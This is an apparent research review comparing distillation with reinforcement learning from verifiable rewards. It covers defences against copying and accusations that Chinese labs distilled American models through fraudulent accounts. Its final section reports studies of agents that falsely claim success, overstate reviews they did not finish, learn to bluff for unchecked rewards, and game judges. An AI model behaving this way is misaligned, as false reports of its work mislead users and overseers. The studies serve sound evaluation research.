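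In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) looked at which questions each method helps with. In their small models, RLVR mainly raised the success rate on easier questions and lowered it on the hardest ones, so pass@1 improved while pass@k often didn't. This is plausibly because GRPO gets almost no signal from the hardest questions, so updates from easier questions can make their rare correct answers even rarer. RLVR also did more than make existing answers more frequent, since the models produced good responses that were missing from their original outputs.

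Distillation sometimes raised both accuracy and pass@k. When the teacher answered problems of a kind the student already knew, only the student's accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues suspect that pass@k improves only if the teacher's text contains knowledge the student lacks, and that copying the teacher's reasoning patterns alone has much the same effect as RLVR.

### The same questions, with and without a teacher

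Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) came closest to the four-way test in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on the same questions with RLVR and with distillation. For distillation, a teacher wrote one answer per question, and the student trained on these answers once. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after RLVR, except for the smallest student, which had a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K and two sets of harder mathematics problems, Minerva Math and MATH500.

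| Student | Before training | RLVR | Distillation | Distillation, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.1% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 65.2% | 79.3% | 84.7% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 30.5% |
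| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 64.7% | 36.6% | not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |

RLVR beat distillation in seven of the eight models. Combining the two methods did best in all five models small enough for the researchers to test it. The combination beat RLVR alone by 6.2 points for the small Llama model and 6.8 for Gemma, but by only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the three Qwen models, and a difference of half a point is too small to rely on.

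In a side experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after RLVR was the teacher, and the same model before RLVR was the student. RLVR had raised the teacher's score from 70.0% to 82.2%. Training on the teacher's answers alone raised the student's score to 80.4%, an estimated 85% of the gain from RLVR. These conditions favoured copying, because an outside copier seldom has the developer's starting model and the test problems resembled the training problems.

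A smaller student closed much less of the gap to its teacher by copying. The 0.5-billion-parameter student started at 24.3%, and its teacher scored 64.6%. Copying raised the student's score to 35.8%, closing 29% of the gap. With RLVR afterwards, the student closed 43% of the gap in total, though most of that improvement was also available without a teacher.

For three of the models, Javaheri and colleagues drew 256 answers to each question and calculated pass@k for k up to 128. RLVR improved accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation improved pass@k more at high k. Distillation thus seems to widen the range of problems a student can sometimes solve, and RLVR then seems to make it solve them more reliably, which would explain why combining the two works. Consistent with this, The Decoder's *AI study reveals key factors behind LLM's long-term reasoning abilities* reports that an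 earlier study by IN.AI, Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University found that fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning made later reinforcement learning more effective.

### Why RLVR can beat a detailed example

It is surprising that RLVR did so well, because a pass or fail gives at most one bit of information per rollout, while a written solution gives guidance at every token. Javaheri and colleagues explain it through the direction in which each method measures the distance between two models. In both formulas, D is the KL divergence:

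D(teacher ‖ student) = E[ log( teacher's probability / student's probability ) ], over the teacher's answers

D(student ‖ teacher) = E[ log( student's probability / teacher's probability ) ], over the student's answers

Fine-tuning on sampled answers provably reduces the first distance on average. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness reduces the second distance, measured against an ideal "teacher" that gives every correct answer the same high probability.

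Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and mixing them leads to a wrong answer. The teacher uses each method 49% of the time and mixes them 2% of the time. The student is too small to match this and has only two options, a broad policy or a narrow one:

| Student | Method 1 | Mixture | Method 2 | D(teacher ‖ student) | D(student ‖ teacher) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 67% |
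| Narrow | 90% | 8% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.59 | 92% |

Fine-tuning leads to the broad policy, because the narrow one gives too little probability to a method that the teacher often uses. The narrow policy scores better on the second distance and is right more often. But on a similar problem where only method 2 works, the broad student succeeds in a third of its attempts and the narrow one in 2%, which is the same pattern as in the pass@k results.

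The argument describes an ideal case, and Javaheri and colleagues call the part about pass@k speculative. In practice, RLVR can reinforce only what the student already produces. This explains the result for Qwen2.5 Math 7B, the only model on which distillation beat RLVR. That model tends to write Python code for a problem and then make up the code's output. Most of its correct answers came from this habit, so RLVR strengthened it. The teacher's solutions contained no code, so distillation removed the habit.

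### Altering the teacher's text

A developer can try to make outputs less useful for training. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that changes which tokens the teacher writes. The developer doesn't have the copier's student, so another small model stands in for it. For each possible next token v, the software estimates how much training on v would harm this stand-in. One fine-tuning step with step size η changes the stand-in's loss ℓ on a chosen task by about

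Δ(v) = η × (gradient of ℓ) · (gradient of log π(v))

where π(v) is the stand-in's probability of the token. A positive value means that learning this token would make the stand-in worse at the task. The teacher then draws its next token with probability proportional to

(teacher's own probability of v) × exp( λ × Δ(v) )

At λ = 0 the text is unchanged. If λ × Δ(v) is 0.69 for one token and 0 for another, the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's doubles. A higher λ harms students more, but it also makes the teacher's own answers worse by pushing it away from the tokens it would normally choose.

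Javaheri and colleagues tested the method on the smallest Qwen student at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal value:

| Text the student copied | Student after fine-tuning | Student after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
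| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

The defence seemed to work right after fine-tuning, but the students at the first two levels fully recovered after RLVR. Only the strongest level left lasting damage, and it also ruined the teacher. A developer who tests such a defence only after fine-tuning could therefore overestimate how well it works.

However, copying added little to the student's score in this test. RLVR alone brought the student to 40.3%, and even the unaltered text added only 0.3 points. The recovery may mostly show that this student could reach about the same score without the teacher's text.

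The small Llama model is a better test because copying the unaltered text helped more there. The student that copied it reached 27.9% after RLVR, compared with 24.3% for RLVR without copying. When the text was altered enough that the teacher lost 10% or 30% of its accuracy, the students reached only 22.3% and 21.4%. The defence therefore still worked after RLVR, although Javaheri and colleagues note that these students may just have had a worse teacher. Weaker settings made almost no difference to the student even before RLVR. A developer would have to give up about a tenth of the teacher's accuracy to get a noticeable effect, and few customers would accept that.

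### Summaries instead of full reasoning

Several companies show users a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the full trace hidden. Javaheri and colleagues tested how much this withholds from a copier. They used an open Qwen teacher, so the full traces were available for comparison, and the small Llama model as the student. One model summarised each trace, keeping the steps and key results but leaving out the full derivations. A small model then expanded the summaries into complete solutions, and the student trained on those. After RLVR, the scores were:

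| Text the student copied | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

The expanded summaries were about as useful as the full traces on the two harder benchmarks, but on GSM8K they did worse than no copying. In a second round of distillation and RLVR with harder questions, the GSM8K score recovered to 49.0%, but the student trained on full traces was then ahead by 2.6 points on Minerva Math and 1.8 on MATH500. Hidden reasoning may therefore matter more as training continues.

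In two control experiments, training on the unmodified summaries gave essentially no benefit after RLVR, nor did training on solutions that the small model wrote without seeing any summaries. The student needed the steps from the teacher's summary, written out in enough detail to learn from.

Students trained on full traces from two commercial teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, averaged 29.1% and 28.8% after RLVR, slightly below the 30.5% with the open Qwen teacher. A more capable teacher brought no advantage with such a small student.

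Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to approximately reconstruct the reasoning. Their evidence covers only mathematics, and the student models in the experiments that combined distillation with RLVR had at most 3 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and a rival could train on many more questions.

### OpenAI's comparison of visible and hidden reasoning

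OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how cybersecurity skills transfer. OpenAI started each training run from the same pretrained student model. In the baseline, the student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. In the other condition, it had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The teacher had worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

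After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better. OKDIARIO reports that after further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of compute tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies this further training as reinforcement learning and says more loosely that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when a model may spend more computation on answering. Neither account gives scores, so the size of the differences is unclear.

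Exact traces may teach a student to reason at length, which helps only when it is allowed to do so. OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The company also has a commercial interest in that protection. Its results suggest that visible outputs are already valuable training data. Both students copied the teacher, so the study measures what exact traces add but not how much of the teacher's ability either student acquired.

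### Why the results conflict

DeepSeek's student learned from a far stronger teacher and about 800,000 examples, while Javaheri and colleagues trained their small Llama student on roughly 8,000 questions with one answer each. More answers to the same questions didn't help their smallest model, but they didn't test anything near DeepSeek's range of material. They also tried filtering in three models, keeping one correct answer out of eight attempts. This raised scores slightly in two of them, from 35.8% to 36.6% for the smallest Qwen student and from 80.1% to 80.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored only 42.9% with filtered answers, compared with 61.1% in the main experiment.

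Learning from a stronger teacher can also lower a student's scores. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from a newer model, Qwen3 14B, its average fell from 70.0% before training to 54.4%. Its GSM8K score stayed above 83%, but its MATH500 score dropped from 64.2% to 38.2%. The student may have lacked the capacity to reason as its teacher did. The tests also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, so a student that copied long reasoning could have run out of space on hard problems.

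The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking even for models of the same size. Javaheri and colleagues compared published versions of Qwen2.5 32B on their three mathematics benchmarks. The model trained with DAPO, a newer RLVR recipe, averaged 93.6%, the model distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%, and a model trained with a simpler RLVR recipe averaged 85.1%. On the harder AIME 2024, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 50% for the DAPO model, while DeepSeek's distilled model scored 72.6%. The easier benchmarks leave little room for differences between strong models, and the limit on answer length may have lowered the distilled model's scores there.

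The measured benefit of copying also depends on the student's model family. Qwen2.5 models improve so readily under RLVR that even random rewards raised a score in one earlier experiment. When Javaheri and colleagues repeated their summary experiment on Qwen2.5 students, the results after RLVR were the same with full traces, expanded summaries or no copied text. Anyone who tested only these models would conclude that copying doesn't help, but the Llama and Gemma results suggest that it gives a real head start.

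The seemingly conflicting results are therefore compatible. Distillation helps most when the teacher knows things that the student can learn but would rarely find by itself. RLVR alone does well when the student already solves many of the training problems some of the time. For a copier who can do both, the order matters more than the choice between them, because distilling first gives the student new successes that RLVR can build on.

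### What is missing for agents

Direct tests of copying on state-checked agent tasks seem rare. Javaheri and colleagues expect their results to carry over to agents, because an agent reveals many intermediate outputs as it works. That is plausible, but an agent's errors change the environment and so can compound over a long run, whereas in mathematics the student can correct errors in its own text.

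Results from existing products can't settle how much of the trained ability can be copied. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest model succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, denies accusations that it distilled American models, so the gap can't be taken as a measure of what copying achieves.

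A copy that still needs RLVR might have a low success rate with an occasional full success. But a weaker base model, less compute or different training tasks could equally produce this pattern. Nobody can work out how much of Kimi K3's ability was copied without knowing what it learned from.

Generated environments like those in *Agent World Model* would make a direct test feasible. A researcher could train a teacher in them with RLVR, record its transcripts and train the four versions of a student. A checker would score every model by the end state it reached in environments none had seen, some with changed rules. The student with copied text and the student without it should have the same number of practice rollouts, so that gains from extra practice aren't mistaken for copied ability.

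The test also needs enough tasks to separate real differences between students from chance. If two equally good students each pass half the time and their results are independent, their scores on a benchmark the size of τ-bench, with 165 tasks and one attempt at each, would differ by 11 points or more in about one comparison in twenty. With 2,000 tasks, that margin falls to about 3 points. The researcher should also record where each failed run first departs from what the teacher would have done and whether the student recovers. This would show whether the student lacks the skill itself or only the ability to recover from its own mistakes, which it might learn by practicing in the environment.

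## How much rival developers gain from copying

In 2026, American AI developers and government agencies accused several Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American models without permission. These companies also run RLVR on a large scale. The dispute is over whether copied text explains much of their progress or mainly gives them a head start on training they would do anyway.

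### Accusations and denials

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's response) with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Most of the exchanges concerned coding and tool use. Around the same time, according to Just Security, OpenAI complained to a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions.

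Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger counts for some of them than the February report, which doesn't state the periods its counts cover.

| Company | Anthropic's report | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
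| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

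OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Activity peaked on 24 and 25 July at 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, and OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. The company links a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no evidence for this link. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts succeeded or how many users had ties to Moonshot.

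The US government went further in April, when a White House memo accused mainly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It adds that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

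The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. But scale shows how much effort a company put into collecting text, and the company may have put even more into its own training. Some details in the advisory also conflict with other records. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. It also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable and names Zhipu as the company targeting it. The agencies may have unpublished evidence.

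Moonshot denies that K3 is a copy. Li (李, 2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, said on 21 July that K3's improvement came mainly from original changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot says that these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. That could be true even if K3 also learned from Claude's outputs, because a developer can fine-tune any architecture on copied text. Huang was also speaking before the September reports. But even Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who publicly attacked K3, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance, according to the same article.

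DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese government has called such claims groundless. In July, researchers said the accusations about K3 lacked evidence, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained text from Claude. It doesn't show how the text got there or how much K3 learned from it, since a model can pick up a name from relatively few examples.

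### What an exchange count measures

Counts of exchanges are hard to convert into an amount of training data. Responding to the February report in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax would then total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he calls a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, totaled 20 billion tokens.

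On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the Olmo 3 data. The volumes are therefore too large to dismiss as small. But few developers would train on everything they collected, and many of the exchanges served other purposes. Anthropic says Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges in ten days, mostly to clean up text it had already extracted. Anthropic also says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of those answers.

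The counts may also be too low, because they include only what Anthropic detected on its own service and could attribute to a company. SenseTime, for example, reportedly bought transcripts from resellers, so other people had sent the original requests. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, treats the providers' figures as unverified lower bounds. It also cites Anthropic's earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the September report's, so adding the two figures could count the same exchanges twice.

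Even an exact count of the exchanges a rival collected wouldn't show how much its model gained. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to bring a 32-billion-parameter student close to R1 in competition mathematics. A company with 151 million exchanges has nearly 200 times as many, but a large part of them may repeat what the model has already learned. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were. If the finding is right, smaller campaigns can also matter.

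### Claude as a grader

In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. Anthropic says this made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If so, DeepSeek was getting part of its training signal from a competitor, which would weaken the argument that reinforcement learning depends only on a developer's own work.

DeepSeek's reported 150,000 exchanges with Claude are too few to grade a large training run. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts, so even if every exchange had graded one rollout, they would have covered less than 3% of that run. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude's verdicts live during training, because it spread its requests over so many accounts.

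After K3's release, Lambert returned to the subject in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He argues that the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders during reinforcement learning, and too unreliable for the benefit to be very large. He suspects that DeepSeek used the verdicts for a small experiment or to start off a model of its own. The second use could matter more than the number of verdicts suggests, because a developer can train a cheaper judge model on 100,000 bought verdicts and then have it grade millions of rollouts, although that judge will also learn Claude's mistakes.

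Where a program can check the environment state, a developer needs environments, tasks and checkers rather than a grader. Anthropic's September report describes developers using Claude for all three. Alibaba used it to help develop environments for reinforcement learning, Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct programmers' working environments from transcripts. A few hundred exchanges could produce an environment that then supports thousands of rollouts, so this kind of help adds little to the number of exchanges counted. It is only partly copying, because the student model doesn't imitate Claude in such an environment and its developer could get similar help from another capable coding model.

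### The argument that copying matters little

In June 2026, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra disputed the idea that Chinese AI progress depends mostly on distillation. He accepts that outputs from frontier models are a very efficient way to get a model started on reasoning. He says developers use them mainly in supervised fine-tuning and in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. According to Millidge, the large gains come later from RLVR on the model's own rollouts, where another model's outputs are a poor fit.

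Millidge also denies that getting a first success is usually what holds RLVR back. He argues that the harder problems are building varied environments that the policy can't exploit, reducing the checker's errors, and handling rollouts from an older version of the policy, and that developers have to solve these themselves. Chinese developers who lost access to American models could still start from a plain base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, or pay experts to write solutions, as Western companies do through data suppliers such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. He thinks Chinese companies copy from models because it is much cheaper.

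Lambert reaches a similar conclusion with more reservations. A fine-tuning set of about a million prompts with good answers is only the start of a long process that includes filtering, more data generation and extensive reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning now accounts for a smaller share of the final performance because developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning. Choosing a teacher is also difficult, because the best one is often a smaller, unexpected model, possibly an open one that anyone can use without breaking a provider's terms.

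He makes an exception for domains that are new to the student model. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A company could write some physics prompts, collect a frontier model's answers and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. He also doubts that Fable 5 had any effect on K3, because the two models came out so close together.

Anthropic's September report weakens one part of Millidge's case. He treats environments and checkers as work that copied reasoning can't replace, but the accused companies apparently had Claude do some of that work too. Losing access to Claude might therefore slow their RLVR even if they no longer needed its answers for fine-tuning. Open models could do some of the work instead, but nobody has published figures on how much slower or worse it would be without Claude.

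### Is a better starting point a small gain?

Suppose a model scores 10% on a set of agent tasks, 30% after fine-tuning on copied text and 80% after RLVR. RLVR added 50 of the 70 points, which fits Millidge's description. But these scores don't show how the model would have done without the copied text. Copying added only 2 points to the final score if the model would have reached 78% with RLVR alone, but 35 points if it would have stalled at 45%. Javaheri and colleagues saw both kinds of result on a small scale, with copying before RLVR helping a small Llama model far more than the Qwen models.

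How much a rival gains from copying depends largely on how often its student model succeeds at the start. As a fallback for a weak student, Millidge suggests repeatedly sampling many of its answers and fine-tuning it on the best ones, though he admits that this uses compute inefficiently. If a student solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it needs 100 million attempts on average to produce 100,000 correct answers. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is a trillion tokens, compared with about a billion from a teacher that nearly always succeeds. The true difference would be smaller, because each round of fine-tuning raises the student's success rate. Even without that improvement, a student that succeeds once in twenty attempts needs only about 20 times as many tokens as the teacher.

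Copying can therefore save a lot of compute on difficult new tasks but very little on familiar ones. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, which is especially valuable to Chinese companies because export controls limit their access to chips, but he wouldn't call it crucial to what they achieve after pretraining. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, while Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months gained. Both could be right, but saving months of work gives a company an important advantage in competition between products, even if a slower route would have led to the same model.

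### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. In its February report, it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for those restrictions, because Chinese progress would otherwise look like proof that the restrictions had failed. Lawfare reports that Anthropic later proposed, in a letter to lawmakers, that the United States "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese developers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. Both companies benefit if investors believe that rivals with cheaper models depend on copying. But they also hold the account records, so they know more than any outside critic about what happened on their services.

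The three agencies belong to a government that treats AI as a contest with China. An analyst quoted by ASIS International says beliefs about how China caught up shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Moonshot also has interests at stake, since it has customers and a reputation for original research to protect, and an admission could expose it to penalties.

The critics have interests too. Millidge says that Zyphra also distils from other companies' models, so tighter restrictions could affect his work. Lambert builds open models with large amounts of synthetic data and argues that Anthropic should be selective about which disputes it pursues. Still, his judgment that DeepSeek's token volume was negligible is more credible because he called Moonshot's and MiniMax's substantial.

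### Evidence that would settle the question

Benchmark scores can't separate the effect of copying from other causes. SCSP's report uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the copying continued throughout 2025, so the gap grew despite it. But American models were also improving, and the gap might have grown further without copying.

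The most direct evidence would come from repeating the same training run with and without copied data, as in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments but at the scale of a commercial model. The experimenter would compare the final scores and the compute each run needed to reach a given score, since copying may save compute without changing the final score. Repeating the comparison in a familiar domain and in a new one would test Lambert's exception.

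A third version should replace the copied data with what the company could realistically get instead, such as outputs from open models, solutions by paid experts or the student's own filtered answers. Without it, the experiment would exaggerate what a company loses when a provider blocks it. A fourth could keep the copied text out of training but let a frontier model help build the environments, to measure that help separately. The base model is a weak point in all these designs. Millidge notes that reasoning traces are now all over the internet, so a student that has supposedly never copied may already have learned from some during pretraining.

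The accused companies could run this test on their own models, and their training records would show which data they kept and when they used it. Anthropic and OpenAI could also run it, using a large model of their own as the teacher and a smaller base model as the student. Anthropic already has results on how much distillation helps. Publishing the scores, the number of exchanges and the results after RLVR would do more to settle the dispute than publishing another count of accounts.

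## Keeping copied text from corrupting one's own training

Many developers fine-tune their policies on text from a teacher model, which may be a rival's, an open one or an older one of their own. The resulting policy can sound more capable than it is, and it may pick up the teacher's faults along with its skills. A developer who controls the environment can check what the policy does, which exposes some of these problems but not all.

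### Claims of success without the work

A policy that imitates successful transcripts also learns their closing sentences, such as "Your refund has been processed", and may learn to write them without learning to process the refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents falsely claim success, using 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families. Of the 1,730 runs that ended in the wrong state, agents claimed success in 45% of those in the airline domain and 48% of those in retail. The rate was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result, but that figure comes from a single domain and 15 false claims.

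On AppWorld, some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. In 75.8% of the failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success", although these agents used older models such as GPT-4o. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, agents in three configurations claimed success in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts.

A reward based on reading the transcript would often reinforce such claims. Advani asked five judge models to tell false successes from real ones, using several prompts. Their best score was 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges rated runs with confident closing language as more complete, regardless of the outcome. Newer judges may do better, but a policy in training also gets better at satisfying its judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026),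 a reference panel rejected 15% to 28% of the rubric criteria that a policy had just learned to satisfy, even when the stronger of two judge models had supplied the training reward.

Recent agents still overstate their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its final report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a typical case in which an agent reported "All changes are in place" after updating one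 form but not the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries.

None of these measurements shows where the habit comes from. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested one possible cause by training small models with rewards that pay for an unchecked claim. In one task, the model inspects a Python function. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the function fails, it earns r, but only if the input really exposes a bug. When the function is buggy, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b, while an honest attempt pays p × r on average, where p is the share of the model's attempts that work. To a first approximation, training favours the bluff when

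b > p × r

In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's models, p = 0.735, so with r = 1, bluffing yields more reward whenever b is above 0.735. They trained models on both sides of this threshold, using logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run that started on the honest side ended in constant bluffing, although some came close early on.

They also compared the checker with a reward given to honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but only the checker's increased as the attempts improved. In nine matched pairs on the bluffing side of the threshold, all nine models with random rewards ended up bluffing, while five of the nine with the checker stayed honest or recovered. When only valid proofs were rewarded, the logic models remained 90% to 99.5% honest throughout.

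A simple classifier could still separate true from false cases using the internal activations of ten models that had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles. Training had apparently changed the models' answers without erasing that distinction from their activations.

State checks can catch errors that don't show in a well-written answer. In *Learning What to Change*, a tutoring agent wrote a good handout on conditional probability, then logged a learning event that changed the student's profile, although the student had done no work. Before training, a judge approved the content of 169 of 180 runs, but 77 of those 169 failed because the agent had skipped a required step or changed records it shouldn't have touched. If the judge's approval were the only reward, about 60% of groups of 8 runs would consist entirely of passes, and the model would learn nothing from them.

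The training reward therefore gave 70% of its weight to checks of the agent's actions and their effects, and 30% to a judge that examined the saved files. Any forbidden change set the whole reward to 0. After training, 23 of the 168 runs with approved content still failed. The experiment included no agent trained on the judge alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the state checks.

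A pure state check gives 0 to a failed run whether the agent admits the failure or claims success, so it reduces false claims only by reducing failures. A developer could add a penalty, for example with a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for an admitted failure and −λ for a false claim. If a policy has a pass rate of p and can't tell whether it has succeeded, trying and then claiming success earns p − (1 − p)λ on average. Once λ exceeds p / (1 − p), which is only 0.25 at a pass rate of 20%, the policy does better by giving up without trying.

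Bottman and Oblomkov tested this kind of reward on school mathematics, where the model could answer "I don't know". At the model's accuracy of 70.1%, the limit was about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model almost always said it didn't know in both runs, but with a penalty of about 3 it kept answering. Agents can avoid this dilemma by looking up the end state before they report.

Text can also affect a reward through the state. In reinforcement learning experiments described in *Gaia2* (2026), a judge model assessed the text an agent wrote into its tool calls. The agent learned to insert increasingly complicated code, which led the judge to pass wrong actions until the developers added a style check. A checker that tests too little encourages similar padding. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy learned to cite eight features in an explanation when only three mattered.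 The lenient checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

### Replaying a teacher's examples

A developer can remove many of a teacher's mistakes before fine-tuning. For each example, a program restores the starting state, replays the recorded actions and runs the checker, and the developer keeps only the examples that pass. Since collected transcripts usually lack the starting state, the developer has to run the teacher in their own environment.

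In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) studied this kind of filtering on workflow schedules and on a planning problem with toy blocks. In the blocks problem, the situation changes partway through a plan, and the model must write a new one. An independent program called VAL checks whether the new plan works.

Qwen3-14B, a model that can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning, first tried 32 problems with reasoning switched on. It had up to eight attempts at each and produced an accepted plan for 24 of them. Salas then fine-tuned the same model on those 24 plans to answer without reasoning. The training used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. On 80 new problems, the results were:

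| Model | Correct plans out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Qwen without reasoning, before training | 1 |
| Qwen with reasoning, before training | 30 |
| Qwen without reasoning, after training | 57 |

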